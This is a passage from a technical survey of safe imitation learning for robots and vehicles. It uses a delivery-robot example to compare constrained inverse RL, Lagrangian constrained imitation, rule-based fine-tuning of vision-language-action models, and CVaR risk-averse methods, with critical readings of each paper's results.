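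The choice between two gravel paths is the most useful because demonstrators can make it without breaking the rule. Taking the shorter path in nine out of ten such runs would be about 40 times as probable for a demonstrator who dislikes steps as for one who likes paving.

The same split could also have come from demonstrators who knew about the 2% chance of a collision and minded a collision as much as 100 steps, but they would have to dislike each step twice as much, at 1.1. Every run reached the door, so the recordings give only a lower bound on the value of a delivery. If the only permitted route took 60 steps, the robot could not tell from the recordings whether the delivery was worth the trip.

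Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward stays reliable under slight changes to the surroundings and any change to the budget only if it matches the true reward exactly, apart from an added constant. If any reward is possible, demonstrations from a single layout can never achieve that match. Designers can get around this by restricting the possible rewards in advance. In the grid experiment, the learner recovered the true reward almost perfectly when the possible rewards were limited to the 20 boundary cells, and slightly less well when they could be on any of the 36 cells. For the robot, the equivalent would be to rule out any liking for paving, which works only if the demonstrators don't care about it.

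### Planning when several rewards fit

If no further recordings are available, the robot has to plan with a set of rewards that all fit. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they choose. Some pick any reward that fits and hope it is the true one. Some minimise the worst shortfall over all the rewards that fit. Others minimise the average shortfall. On the two new paths, with only the two readings in play and equal weight on each, the methods lead to different behaviour:

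| Method | What the robot does | Shortfall if they dislike steps | Shortfall if they like paving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one: dislike of steps | always gravel | 0 | 2.2 |
| Pick one: liking for paving | always paved | 1.1 | 0 |
| Smallest worst case | gravel one time in three | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Smallest average | always paved | 1.1 | 0 |

Lazzati and Metelli favour the average as a compromise between optimism and excessive caution. They also prove that the policy with the smallest average shortfall is the best policy for the average reward, which makes it simple to compute. Choosing the weights is difficult. They show that a common choice, treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They propose weights that treat all policies alike. For noisy demonstrators, the average reward for an action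 is then the logarithm of how often they took it.

At the robot's fork, that gives −0.1 for crossing and −2.3 for going round, the same gap of 2.2. With crossing forbidden, the robot goes round. But this reward generalises poorly because it depends on turning one way at one place, not on distance or paving. Their estimator gives the lowest possible reward to every step in a place no demonstrator visited. Given the two new paths, the robot would take the gravel one only because it has fewer unvisited steps. They ran simulations on 10 × 10 grids where the arrow actions worked in reverse for the learner, and some runs closed off cells. The resulting policies mostly replayed the demonstrators' actions. The simulations assumed full knowledge of the demonstrators' policy and did not measure safety or performance.

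This is still the closest recent work to the robot's problem, since it limits only the learner, not the demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) belongs to a related line of research on demonstrators who fall short of the best policy, which is a different failing from breaking a rule.

### A model checker in the learning loop

Zhou and Li put the safety check inside the inference. Their learner builds on apprenticeship learning, an older method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as closeness to certain cells, with unknown weights. A policy's feature totals are the average amounts of each feature it collects over a run, with later steps counting less. Two policies with the same totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the demonstrators' totals does as well as they do without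 finding the true weights.

The designers write the limit in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about chance and time. For the 8 × 8 grid the limit was:

**P≤0.2 [ true U≤64 unsafe ]**

U stands for "until". The part in brackets describes runs that reach an unsafe cell within 64 steps, with no condition on the cells before it, and the formula requires the probability of such runs to be at most 20%. A model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities from a model, can then test any policy against the formula without running the robot. The learning loop works as follows:

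1. The learner proposes weights and computes the best policy for them.
2. The model checker calculates how likely that policy is to break the limit.
3. A policy that passes joins a pool of safe candidates. For one that fails, another program finds a counterexample, the smallest set of unsafe runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
4. The learner picks new weights that favour the demonstrators over the safe candidates, and the safe candidates over the counterexamples.

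If the limit is 5% and a policy has three unsafe runs, with probabilities of 4%, 3% and 1%, the counterexample consists of the first two, whose combined probability of 7% exceeds the limit. It substitutes for the failed demonstrations that nobody recorded.

A number k between 0 and 1 sets the balance in the last step, and at k = 1 the learner only imitates. After each failure, k moves halfway back to the last value that gave a safe policy. After each success, it returns to 1. The loop ends when a safe policy is close enough to the demonstrators, when k has almost stopped moving, or after 50 rounds. It returns the safe policy it found that is closest to the demonstrators.

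On the grid, plain apprenticeship learning had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. The loop reduced this to 19.0% under a limit of 20% and to 4.2% under a limit of 5%. Zhou and Li also tried two standard control tasks with 2,000 demonstrations each. In one, a cart must keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps without letting it lean too far while the cart is off centre. In the other, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill within 66 steps without speeding near the edges.

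| Limit | Cart: chance of a breach | Cart: steps upright | Car: chance of a breach | Car: steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain apprenticeship learning) | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 50% | not tested | not tested | 47.2% | 55 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never arrives |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | not tested | not tested |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | not tested | not tested |
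| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 | 0% | never arrives |

Every policy met its limit. Moderate limits reduced performance only slightly on the car task, but more on the cart task. Zhou and Li attribute the losses under strict limits to having less freedom to move, but this can't fully explain the losses on the car task. All 2,000 demonstrations reached the top without speeding near the edges, in 40 steps on average, so fast runs that obey the constraint are possible. The loop did not find a policy that produced them reliably.

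If the loop starts from a safe policy, it is guaranteed to return a policy that meets the limit and is at least as close to the demonstrators as the starting one. This guarantee is weak if the starting policy is useless. On the grid, for example, staying in the first cell forever is safe, and in the worst case the loop returns that same policy.

The guarantee also holds only for the model that the checker uses. For the cart and the car, Zhou and Li built that model from sampled data. The table's step counts for these tasks come from the simulators, but its breach rates were calculated from the model, not measured. If the model understates the danger, the real breach rate could exceed the limit.

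Large environments are another obstacle. One round took about 1.4 seconds on the 8 × 8 grid, 3.3 seconds on a 32 × 32 grid and 57 seconds on a 64 × 64 grid, which has 4,096 cells. A delivery robot that tracks its position on a 100 × 100 map, its heading (eight options) and its battery level (ten options) could be in 800,000 different situations. The learner also depends on the designers' choice of features, since it can learn to penalize only what those features can express.

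Zhao's (2022) master's project, *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning*, extended the loop to several agents that share their surroundings. Each agent has its own reward, and what happens next depends on all their actions together. Delivery robots need this because a route that is safe for one may not be safe if another is coming the other way. Adding agents makes the size problem worse, however, since two robots on an 8 × 8 grid already have 64 × 64 = 4,096 joint positions, as many as the largest grid that Zhou and Li timed. Zhao evaluated the method on a grid with two agents.

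### Staying close to demonstrators who broke the rule

Zhou and Li's loop does not require safe demonstrations, although all of theirs were safe. When the demonstrators are unsafe, it is doubtful whether the safe policy closest to theirs is the one we want. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher who ignores a limit that the learner must obey. In its example, an agent on a grid earns 1.0 for collecting a star and 0.9 for collecting a plus sign, and the objects reappear immediately. The teacher goes to the nearest star and stays there. The learner must keep its probability of being next to a green cell at or below 10%.

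To simplify their example, suppose every star is next to a green cell and no plus sign is. The learner can then spend only 10% of its time on stars. The policy closest to the teacher's collects only those stars, since the teacher never collected a plus sign, and earns about 0.1 a step. Spending the other 90% of the time on plus signs would raise that to 0.91. A learner that inferred the true reward and replanned would do this, but it can't infer that reward from a teacher who only collects stars, because the demonstrations show only that stars are at least as good as plus signs.

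Tschiatschek and colleagues propose that the teacher find the best policy within the learner's limit and demonstrate that instead. If the teacher doesn't know the limit, the two can work in rounds, with the teacher adjusting the demonstrations to what the learner does. The delivery firm could do the same by roping off the strip and recording the job again. The new runs would contain the turn away from the strip that most of the old ones lack. The firm should keep the old recordings too, because demonstrators who have no shortcut available can't show how much they mind the longer walk.

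## Training a policy to imitate within the constraint

Recording the job again takes time, and the planning methods need a model of the surroundings, which designers rarely have for a robot that steers by camera. They can instead train on the old recordings and put the stated limit into the training problem, so that the policy copies the demonstrators as closely as the limit allows. This is constrained imitation:

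**minimise D(π, demonstrations) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d**

D measures how far the policy's behaviour is from the demonstrators', and the limit is the same cap on average cost as in a CMDP. Closeness to the demonstrators replaces the reward, so the method doesn't need to infer one. It therefore has the weakness shown in the star-collecting example, where the permitted policy closest to the teacher's earned far less than the best permitted one.

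For the delivery robot, D can be the ordinary loss of behaviour cloning, where p is the probability of crossing:

**loss(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)**

The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it equals 0.33, and it rises steadily as p falls. With a budget of 5%, the best permitted policy again uses the whole budget and has a loss of 2.70.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Neural networks learn by taking small steps that reduce a loss, and those steps don't respect a limit on their own. The usual remedy is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a penalty weight λ and adjusts the weight during training:

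1. Choose a starting value for λ, such as zero.
2. Adjust the policy to reduce loss(π) + λ · J_C(π).
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
4. Change λ by α · (cost − d), where α is a step size, but never let λ fall below zero. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while there is budget to spare.
5. Return to step 2.

The process settles where the penalty balances the pull of the recordings. For the robot, that pull is 0.9/p − 0.1/(1 − p), which at p = 0.05 is 18 − 0.1, or about 17.9. The designers would be unlikely to guess this value, but they don't have to, because they only choose the 5% limit.

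The step size still matters. The table assumes that the policy adapts fully to each new weight.

| Updates to λ | Step size 10: weight | Step size 10: runs that cross | Step size 100: weight | Step size 100: runs that cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 8.5 | 10.5% | 85 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 7.5% | 51.8 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 13.9 | 6.4% | 25.9 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 16.4 | 5.5% | 17.9 | 5.0% |

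With the small step, the robot is still over its budget after 50 updates. With the large one, it becomes too cautious and takes dozens of updates to recover. In real training, the policy adapts only partly before the weight changes again, so the weight keeps rising after the policy has begun to improve. The policy then becomes too cautious, the weight drops, and the violations return. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* warns of this oscillation and of results that depend on the starting weight, and describes the limit as only "softly" satisfied.

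### When the budget is zero

The designers said "never", so the budget is zero and the behaviour-cloning loss stops being useful. As with *OSIL*, the loss is infinite for every policy that never crosses, including one that never leaves the depot, so it can't be used to tell useful policies from useless ones among those that obey the constraint. The Lagrangian method would raise the weight forever. Cutting crossings to 1% takes a weight of about 90, and cutting them to 0.1% takes about 900.

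The trouble comes from the direction of the comparison. Behaviour cloning checks how probable the demonstrators' actions are under the policy. The reversed divergence checks how common the policy's actions are among the demonstrators:

**D(p) = p ln(p / 0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.1)**

At p = 0 the reversed divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, because 10 of the 100 demonstrators went round. If all 100 had crossed, it would be infinite too.

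Adversarial imitation makes a third comparison by training a second network to tell the learner's steps from the demonstrators'. It rewards the learner when that network mistakes the learner's steps for the demonstrators'. In its standard form, this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the policy and the demonstrators with the average of the two and is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. To add a limit on cost, designers can subtract λ times the cost from the learner's reward. This idea dates from 2022 or earlier, since *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) cites a paper called *Lagrangian generative adversarial imitation learning with safety*.

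| Measure of distance | Weight for 5% crossings | Weight for 0.1% crossings | Distance at zero crossings | The same, if all 100 had crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 17.9 | 900 | infinite | infinite |
| Reversed divergence | 5.1 | 9.1 | 2.3 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

For a hard constraint, designers should avoid the behaviour-cloning loss unless they first remove the forbidden actions from the data. Even with the other two measures, no finite weight brings the crossings to exactly zero. To get zero, designers have to remove the forbidden action from the policy's options and have it imitate using only the remaining actions. This is easy on a map with one marked strip, but harder for a car at speed, which has no single forbidden action because the mistake that puts it into a wall may have come a second earlier.

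### Racing close to the walls

Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, dealt with that case by adding a safety term to the imitation loss. They assume that some of the demonstrations are unsafe. The loss for one step is:

**squared distance from the expert's action − λ ln(probability that the next situation is safe)**

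A situation is safe if some controller could still complete the task from it without hitting anything. With λ = 10, the safety term is 0.1 when the estimated probability that a situation is safe is 99%, 6.9 at 50% and 46 at 1%. The term therefore penalizes an error toward the wall much more than an equal error away from it, whereas plain imitation penalizes both equally.

Two further networks supply the estimate. One predicts the next situation from the current one and the action, and the other predicts whether a situation is safe. Nobody labels the data by hand. Every situation on a successful lap counts as safe. A situation from a failed run counts as unsafe unless nearby situations from successful laps surround it, since a run that ends in the wall is usually safe at first.

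Cao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, with a policy that saw only a camera image and the car's speeds. It completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while plain imitation never completed more than 10. Its laps averaged 5.67 seconds, about 18% slower than the expert's 4.81. When the policy could see the car's exact state, its lap times were similar to the expert's, so the camera probably accounts for much of that gap. They stopped training when test performance peaked, which makes the result look better, and they set λ by hand for each experiment.

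A fixed λ doesn't fully enforce the constraint when the penalty is the squared distance from the safe set. Suppose the demonstrators drive 50 cm over a line and the imitation loss is also a squared distance. The policy settles 50 / (1 + λ) cm over the line, which is 4.5 cm at λ = 10 and 0.5 cm at λ = 100. This happens because the penalty's gradient shrinks to zero as the car approaches the line, while the imitation loss's gradient doesn't. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) proves a general version of this result.

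The proposed method trains for imitation and safety in separate steps. Training takes one step toward the expert's actions, then up to eight steps that pull the policy's own actions toward the nearest safe ones. For the race car, the expert was a program that broke the limits in 31 of 120 test runs. During training, the policy drove part of the time, and the expert showed what it would have done in the situations the policy reached. A safety check that runs only in training supplied the nearest safe actions.

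| Training method | Test runs with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert itself | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the expert's actions after safety correction | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 (the best tried) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Lagrangian penalty, two settings | 15.6% and 12.8% | 5.201 and 5.178 |
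| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Raising the fixed penalty from 0.1 to 10 made the policy slower and less safe. A high weight in a combined loss needs smaller training steps to stay stable, and when Cao and Borrelli shrank the steps, the policy never learned to drive. The Lagrangian version did little better than plain imitation. The policy that copied only corrected actions still broke the limits in 6.7% of runs, which is more evidence that training on safe demonstrations doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

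The alternating method seems to work by changing the training data, rather than for the reason its theory suggests. Cao and Borrelli prove that the policy's actions approach the safe set, but under assumptions that they say fail in the racing test. Only 6% to 7.5% of the situations in the safety steps needed any correction, and most of the effect of each safety step fell on situations that needed none. A plain imitator trained from scratch on data collected by a run of the alternating method broke the limits in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 when trained on data from a plain imitation run. The alternating method's data is safer to copy because a policy that learns caution early visits safer places, where the expert's advice is also safer.

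Both racing studies took place entirely in simulation, and the proof covers only the situations in the training data. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a safety filter as a fallback.

### Highway Code rules as a reward

Designers can also train a model to imitate first and teach it the rules afterwards. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, using provisions of the Highway Code, the British government's guide for road users. Their policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs actions for a vehicle or robot. They first fine-tuned it to copy a programmed driver, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator, each paired with the driver's action.

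They wrote three rules as logical checks:

- **Speed:** the car must stay below the lowest of several thresholds, which depend on the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- **Following distance:** the gap to the vehicle ahead must be at least a base stopping distance, lengthened for poor conditions.
- **Priority:** the car must start to slow for people it has to give way to, such as pedestrians at a zebra crossing.

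In the next stage, the model proposed four actions for each recorded scene. A simple physics model projected the car a short way ahead under each action, and the checker gave each rule that applied a score of +1 if the car kept it and −1 if not. The reward was the average score, plus a bonus of up to 0.05, minus the squared distance from the programmed driver's action. Training then made the higher-reward actions in each group of four more probable.

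This is a fixed penalty, not a Lagrangian, and it has no budget, but its size favours the rules. If only one rule applies, keeping it instead of breaking it improves the objective by 2.05, while the largest possible departure from the demonstrated throttle worsens it by 1. Obeying the rule therefore outweighs imitation whenever a change of throttle is enough to satisfy it. If three rules apply, keeping each one improves the objective by only 0.68, so imitation can outweigh a rule when obeying it takes a very large change of throttle.

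On about 3,600 held-out images, the best of three training variants gave these results:

| Check | Imitation alone | With the rule reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Speed in poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Priority, all pedestrian and child scenes | 0% | 100% |
| Following distance, by type of scene | 75% to 87% | 2 to 4 points higher |
| All checks together | 92.9% | 97.6% |

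Imitation alone scored 92.9% overall, but the model never slowed for a pedestrian when it had to. The other two variants raised priority compliance to between 86% and 90%. Following distance barely improved under any of them. Dagda and colleagues suggest that it depends on what other vehicles do over a longer period, which a policy can't learn well from a check on a short projection.

They attribute the failure on icy roads to demonstrations that did not always obey the rules. That is plausible, since the programmed driver they describe reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, and they do not mention it slowing for ice. But the imitation was also poor. Its average throttle error was 47% of the full range, while always choosing half throttle would give an error of at most 50%. The rule reward, which includes a penalty for departing from the driver's actions, cut this error to 19%, so some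 of the improvement may come from better copying. The source of the icy scenes is also unclear, because they describe only clear and rainy weather in the simulation.

The perfect score on priority also looks fragile. Dagda and colleagues retrained the best variant three times, each time leaving one rule out of the reward. The priority violation rate rose from 0% to 6.1% without the priority rule, but it also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. This doesn't fit their conclusion that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour.

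All the data came from a simulator. The tests were offline, so the model proposed actions for recorded scenes, and its actions did not affect what happened next. The same checker, fed by the same image-reading model, gave the training reward and the test score, so a mistake in either would have looked like success. A car that starts to brake too late to stop still passes the priority check. Neither the reward nor the tests measured whether the car reached its destination. The best variant braked in 38.7% of straight driving, compared with about 30% for the others, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. The experiment shows that a rule reward can override bad habits in the demonstrations, but it does not show whether the policy still pursues the demonstrated goal.

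### Cost budgets for robot models

Designers need to run the policy to find out whether it still achieves the goal. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot vision-language-action model in simulation as a constrained Markov decision process. They deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour, then applied reinforcement learning with a limit on safety violations. The demonstrations supply only the starting policy, which is then trained to succeed at the task rather than to stay close to the demonstrators. They report average improvements of 83.58% in safety and 3.85% in task performance over the previous best method.

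*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective. Once training ends, nothing enforces the boundary, and the robot's safety depends on what the network outputs. The tests in *SafeDojo* (2026) illustrate the problem well because they compare the predicted cost with the budget and also count real collisions.

*SafeDojo* avoids risky trial and error by training inside a video world model, a network that predicts the images that would follow from a series of actions. A classifier scores the imagined frames for progress on the task, and another network predicts the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. A run's risk score is the average of its 16 highest predicted collision chances. The limit is 0.2, and a Lagrangian weight rises while the average risk score exceeds it.

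The tests used a simulated robot arm among obstacles. A run counted as a safe success if the arm finished the task without touching an obstacle. Every method started from the same model, trained on collision-free demonstrations.

| Training after imitation | Safe success, obstacles near the target | Safe success, obstacles along the path (not seen in training) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 43.4% |
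| *SafeVLA* | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| *SafeDojo* | 53.3% | 49.6% |

The policy the developers selected had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget. With the obstacles near the target, however, the arm completed the task in 64.5% of runs and did so without a collision in only 53.3%, so in about one run in nine it succeeded but hit something. The limit applied to an average of predictions inside an imagined world, and the developers point out that meeting it does not establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint.

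The automatic weight still required guessing a starting value. On one task, safe success was 58% with a starting weight of 0.2, 38% with 0.1 and 26% with 0.6. Training makes only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting weight affects the early runs and the course of later training. Freezing the weight on the same task lowered safe success from 48% to 46% and raised overall success from 60% to 68%.

In tests on a physical robot arm, *SafeDojo* achieved 70% safe success over five tasks, the highest of the methods compared. Its developers caution that there were few trials.

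### Whether the robot can still recover

A budget on average cost permits violations even when training works perfectly and the costs are exact, most obviously because training uses up any positive budget wherever doing so brings the policy closest to the demonstrators. Suppose the delivery robot serves a pharmacy and an office equally often, and demonstrators crossed the strip on 99% of pharmacy runs and 60% of office runs. Under a joint budget of 5%, behaviour cloning with a Lagrangian produces a policy that crosses on 6.3% of pharmacy runs and 3.7% of office runs. The average is exactly 5%, but someone standing on the pharmacy route faces more risk than the designers intended.

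The cost also stays at zero until the robot enters the strip, even if it can no longer avoid entering. Suppose the robot is heading for the strip at full speed and needs 1 metre to stop. It can still stop in time from 3 metres away but not from half a metre, yet the cost is zero at both distances. Training can learn to predict future cost, but the prediction is normally an average over what the current policy would do, so it doesn't separate states where the policy is about to make a mistake from states where it has already made one.

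Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, build their training around that distinction. They use a quantity from control theory, shown here without its discount factor:

**V(s) = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest margin ℓ along the run that starts at s**

The margin ℓ is positive in safe situations and negative in a breach. If ℓ is the robot's distance from the strip, V is 2 metres at a distance of 3, since the robot can stop 2 metres short. At half a metre V is −0.5, because even immediate braking carries the robot half a metre in. The situations with negative V form the backward reachable tube, which run-time filters also rely on. A network learns an estimate of this value for each situation and action, and training then depends on it:

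1. If the estimate for the policy's action is above a small threshold, the policy learns only from task reward, with no safety penalty at all.
2. Otherwise the policy learns only to raise the estimate, which moves it toward recovery.
3. A Lagrangian-style weight sets how strongly the recovery step pushes, and rises while the average cost exceeds a budget.

An ordinary Lagrangian penalises cost everywhere, which can make a policy too cautious in safe areas. Here the robot's penalty is zero at 3 metres and large at half a metre.

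The margin comes from a vision-language model, which scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading toward it. The designers weight and add the scores, then calibrate them with one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened. The default questions concern only obstacles, so the designers would have to add one for a constraint like "never enter the strip".

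Tayal and Nambi compared their method with *SafeVLA* on five simulated tasks, with 200 test runs each. A run succeeds only if the robot reaches its goal with no violation.

| Task | Success, *SafeVLA* | Success, *ShieldVLA* | Cost per run, *SafeVLA* | Cost per run, *ShieldVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Driving a small robot indoors | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
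| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

They report that their method's safety cost is 57% lower on average and its success rate 0.13 higher. The success figure matches these results, but the cost figure doesn't. The five reductions average 47%, and the total cost over all five tasks falls by 55%. The comparison also supports the older method, *SafeVLA*, which cut cost by 34% to 94% relative to fine-tuning with no safety term and raised success on every task.

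To test whether switching between reward and recovery explained the method's performance, Tayal and Nambi kept the same learned safety estimate but used it as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. On the indoor driving task, success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80. This is the most useful comparison in the paper, although it covers only one task.

Replacing the graded margin with a plain signal for collision or no collision cut the cost by more than half on the indoor driving and arm tasks, from 6.90 to 2.80 and from 3.50 to 1.20, but success dropped to 31% and 25%. On the two household tasks, the graded margin had the lower cost. A designer with a hard constraint might still prefer the plain signal on the tasks where it was safer, despite more failed deliveries.

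Tayal and Nambi do not claim a guarantee, because the safety estimate is learned from limited data and a fallible scorer. They add that training needs enough experience close to the boundary, which is hard to collect when unsafe events are very rare. The finished policy also runs without a filter, so errors in the estimate directly affect the robot's behaviour. Even on its best task, nearly a third of its runs missed the goal or broke a limit.

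## Imitation that accounts for rare, severe losses

An objective based on averages gives little weight to a rare disaster. For the delivery robot, a 2% chance of a collision adds only 2 steps to the average, while crossing the strip saves 4. Designers can change this by counting the worst runs separately during training.

### The average of the worst runs

Let a run's loss be its number of steps plus any collision penalty. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst given fraction of runs. If that fraction is α and the loss is Z, then:

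**CVaR_α(Z) = minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / α }**

E is the average over all runs, and ν is a threshold above which losses count extra. For crossing the strip, the best threshold is 8, the loss of a run without a collision. A collision adds 100 to this loss and happens 2% of the time, so with α = 5% the CVaR is 8 + 0.02 × 100 / 0.05 = 48. Counting runs gives the same answer, since the worst five in 100 are two collisions at 108 and three ordinary crossings at 8, which average 48. Every run round the strip has a loss of 12, so the CVaR of that route is also 12.

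The designers can then minimise the average loss plus λ times the CVaR. Crossing scores 10 + 48λ and going round scores 12 + 12λ, so the robot goes round once λ exceeds about 0.056. The choice of α matters as much as the choice of λ:

| Worst fraction of runs | CVaR of crossing | Robot goes round if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 108 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 48 | 0.056 |
| 10% | 28 | 0.125 |
| 30% | 14.7 | 0.75 |
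| 50% | 12 | never |

Value at risk, an older measure, is the loss that only a chosen fraction of runs exceed. At 5%, it is 8 for crossing and 12 for going round, so crossing has the lower value at risk, and would even if a collision counted as a million steps. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR partly because value at risk ignores how large the losses beyond its threshold are.

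### Same averages, worse tail

A learner can match its demonstrators' average behaviour and still do worse than they do in its worst runs. Suppose the robot's route has two ramps, and taking a ramp fast jolts the parcel, which survives one jolt but not two. Every demonstrator takes exactly one ramp fast, half of them the first and half the second. A clone that sees only its current position takes each ramp fast half the time. It averages one jolt per run, as the demonstrators do, but it jolts the parcel twice in a quarter of its runs. Over the worst 5% of runs, the clone averages two jolts and the demonstrators average one.

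Small imitation errors also grow in the tail. If demonstrators always go round the strip, and a clone copies them except for a 100-step collision in 1% of runs, the average loss rises from 12 to 13. The CVaR at 5% rises from 12 to 32, an increase 20 times as large. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove more generally that when the learner's average behaviour is within a given distance of the expert's, the gap in CVaR can still be at least 1/α times that distance.

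### RAIL

Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) was the first method to add CVaR to adversarial imitation. Santara, Naik and colleagues (*RAIL*, 2017) started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), the standard adversarial method. They compared GAIL's worst runs with those of the expert programs it had copied, on five simulated movement tasks. The table gives the average reward in the worst 10% of runs, so higher is better.

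| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL had a worse tail than the expert on every task except Walker. RAIL adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective. The learner doesn't know the true loss, so RAIL uses the score from GAIL's second network, the one that tries to tell the learner's steps from the demonstrators'. Each round of training works as follows:

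1. The learner runs its current policy and adds up the scores in each run.
2. The algorithm estimates the CVaR of those totals from the current threshold ν.
3. The second network updates to separate learner from demonstrators better, and also to raise the CVaR.
4. The policy updates to look more like the demonstrators, with an extra push away from runs that exceeded ν. The push is proportional to the excess.
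5. The threshold ν moves a step toward its best value.

In the worst 10% of runs, RAIL did better than GAIL on all five tasks and better than the expert on three. But Santara and colleagues estimated each figure from 50 runs, so the worst 10% is only five runs, and one more or one fewer fall could change the ranking. Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not see it perform so poorly. They point out that the policy is the only source of randomness in these simulators. They also found what looks like an error in one of RAIL's gradient formulas.

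A more basic limitation is that the score measures unfamiliarity rather than harm. A collision can get the same score as a harmless step that no demonstrator took. The delivery robot would sometimes collide during its own training runs, and the second network would flag those collisions because the firm had not kept recordings that ended in one. If the firm had kept them, collisions would look like normal demonstrator behaviour.

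### Risk-sensitive GAIL

Lacotte and colleagues wanted the learner to do at least as well as the expert on the tail. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL, starts from this problem:

**minimise E[Z_learner] subject to CVaR_α(Z_learner) ≤ CVaR_α(Z_expert)**

The method turns the limit into a penalty with a Lagrangian weight, chosen by trying a few values. Since the true loss is unknown, the learner trains against whichever loss makes it look worst compared with the expert. The paper shows that RAIL compares the learner's tail with the expert's average behaviour, so RAIL doesn't account for the expert's own attitude to risk.

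They added randomness to four simulated test tasks. In the pole-balancing task, for example, a push to the left has a 20% chance of having anywhere from zero to eight times its normal force. The table shows average reward plus a multiple of the average reward in the worst 30% of runs, so higher is better. The multiple is 0.5 for the first two tasks and 0.05 for the others. The ranges are 95% intervals over ten repetitions.

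| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 479 | 350 ± 31 | 398 ± 11 | 425 ± 11 |
| Pendulum | −362 | −1,656 ± 63 | −1,973 ± 106 | −1,616 ± 109 |
| Hopper | 6,375 | 5,673 ± 202 | 5,895 ± 231 | 5,882 ± 209 |
| Walker | 7,973 | 6,809 ± 269 | 7,194 ± 251 | 7,226 ± 239 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL clearly outperformed plain GAIL and RAIL on pole balancing. On the pendulum, it matched plain GAIL, and both outperformed RAIL. RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL performed about equally well on Hopper and Walker. Lacotte and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for risk-sensitive GAIL when they average only the ten best of the last 100 policies. But they used the results themselves to pick those ten, separately for each measure, and RAIL still had a slightly better combined score on Hopper.

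The experiments used 100 expert runs for every algorithm, whereas GAIL's original experiments used between 1 and 20 on similar tasks. The larger number is needed because only runs in the tail help to estimate the tail, which leaves 30 useful runs at a worst fraction of 30% and would leave five at 5%. The settings for the first two tasks would also be too lenient for the delivery robot. At a worst fraction of 30% and a weight of 0.5, crossing scores 17.3 and going round scores 18, where lower is better, so the robot would cross.

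### Matching the whole distribution

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL capture only a small part of a demonstrator's attitude to risk, because they match only an average and one CVaR. They also object that both methods produce policies without memory, and they construct a three-step task in which no such policy can come close to the demonstrator's spread of outcomes.

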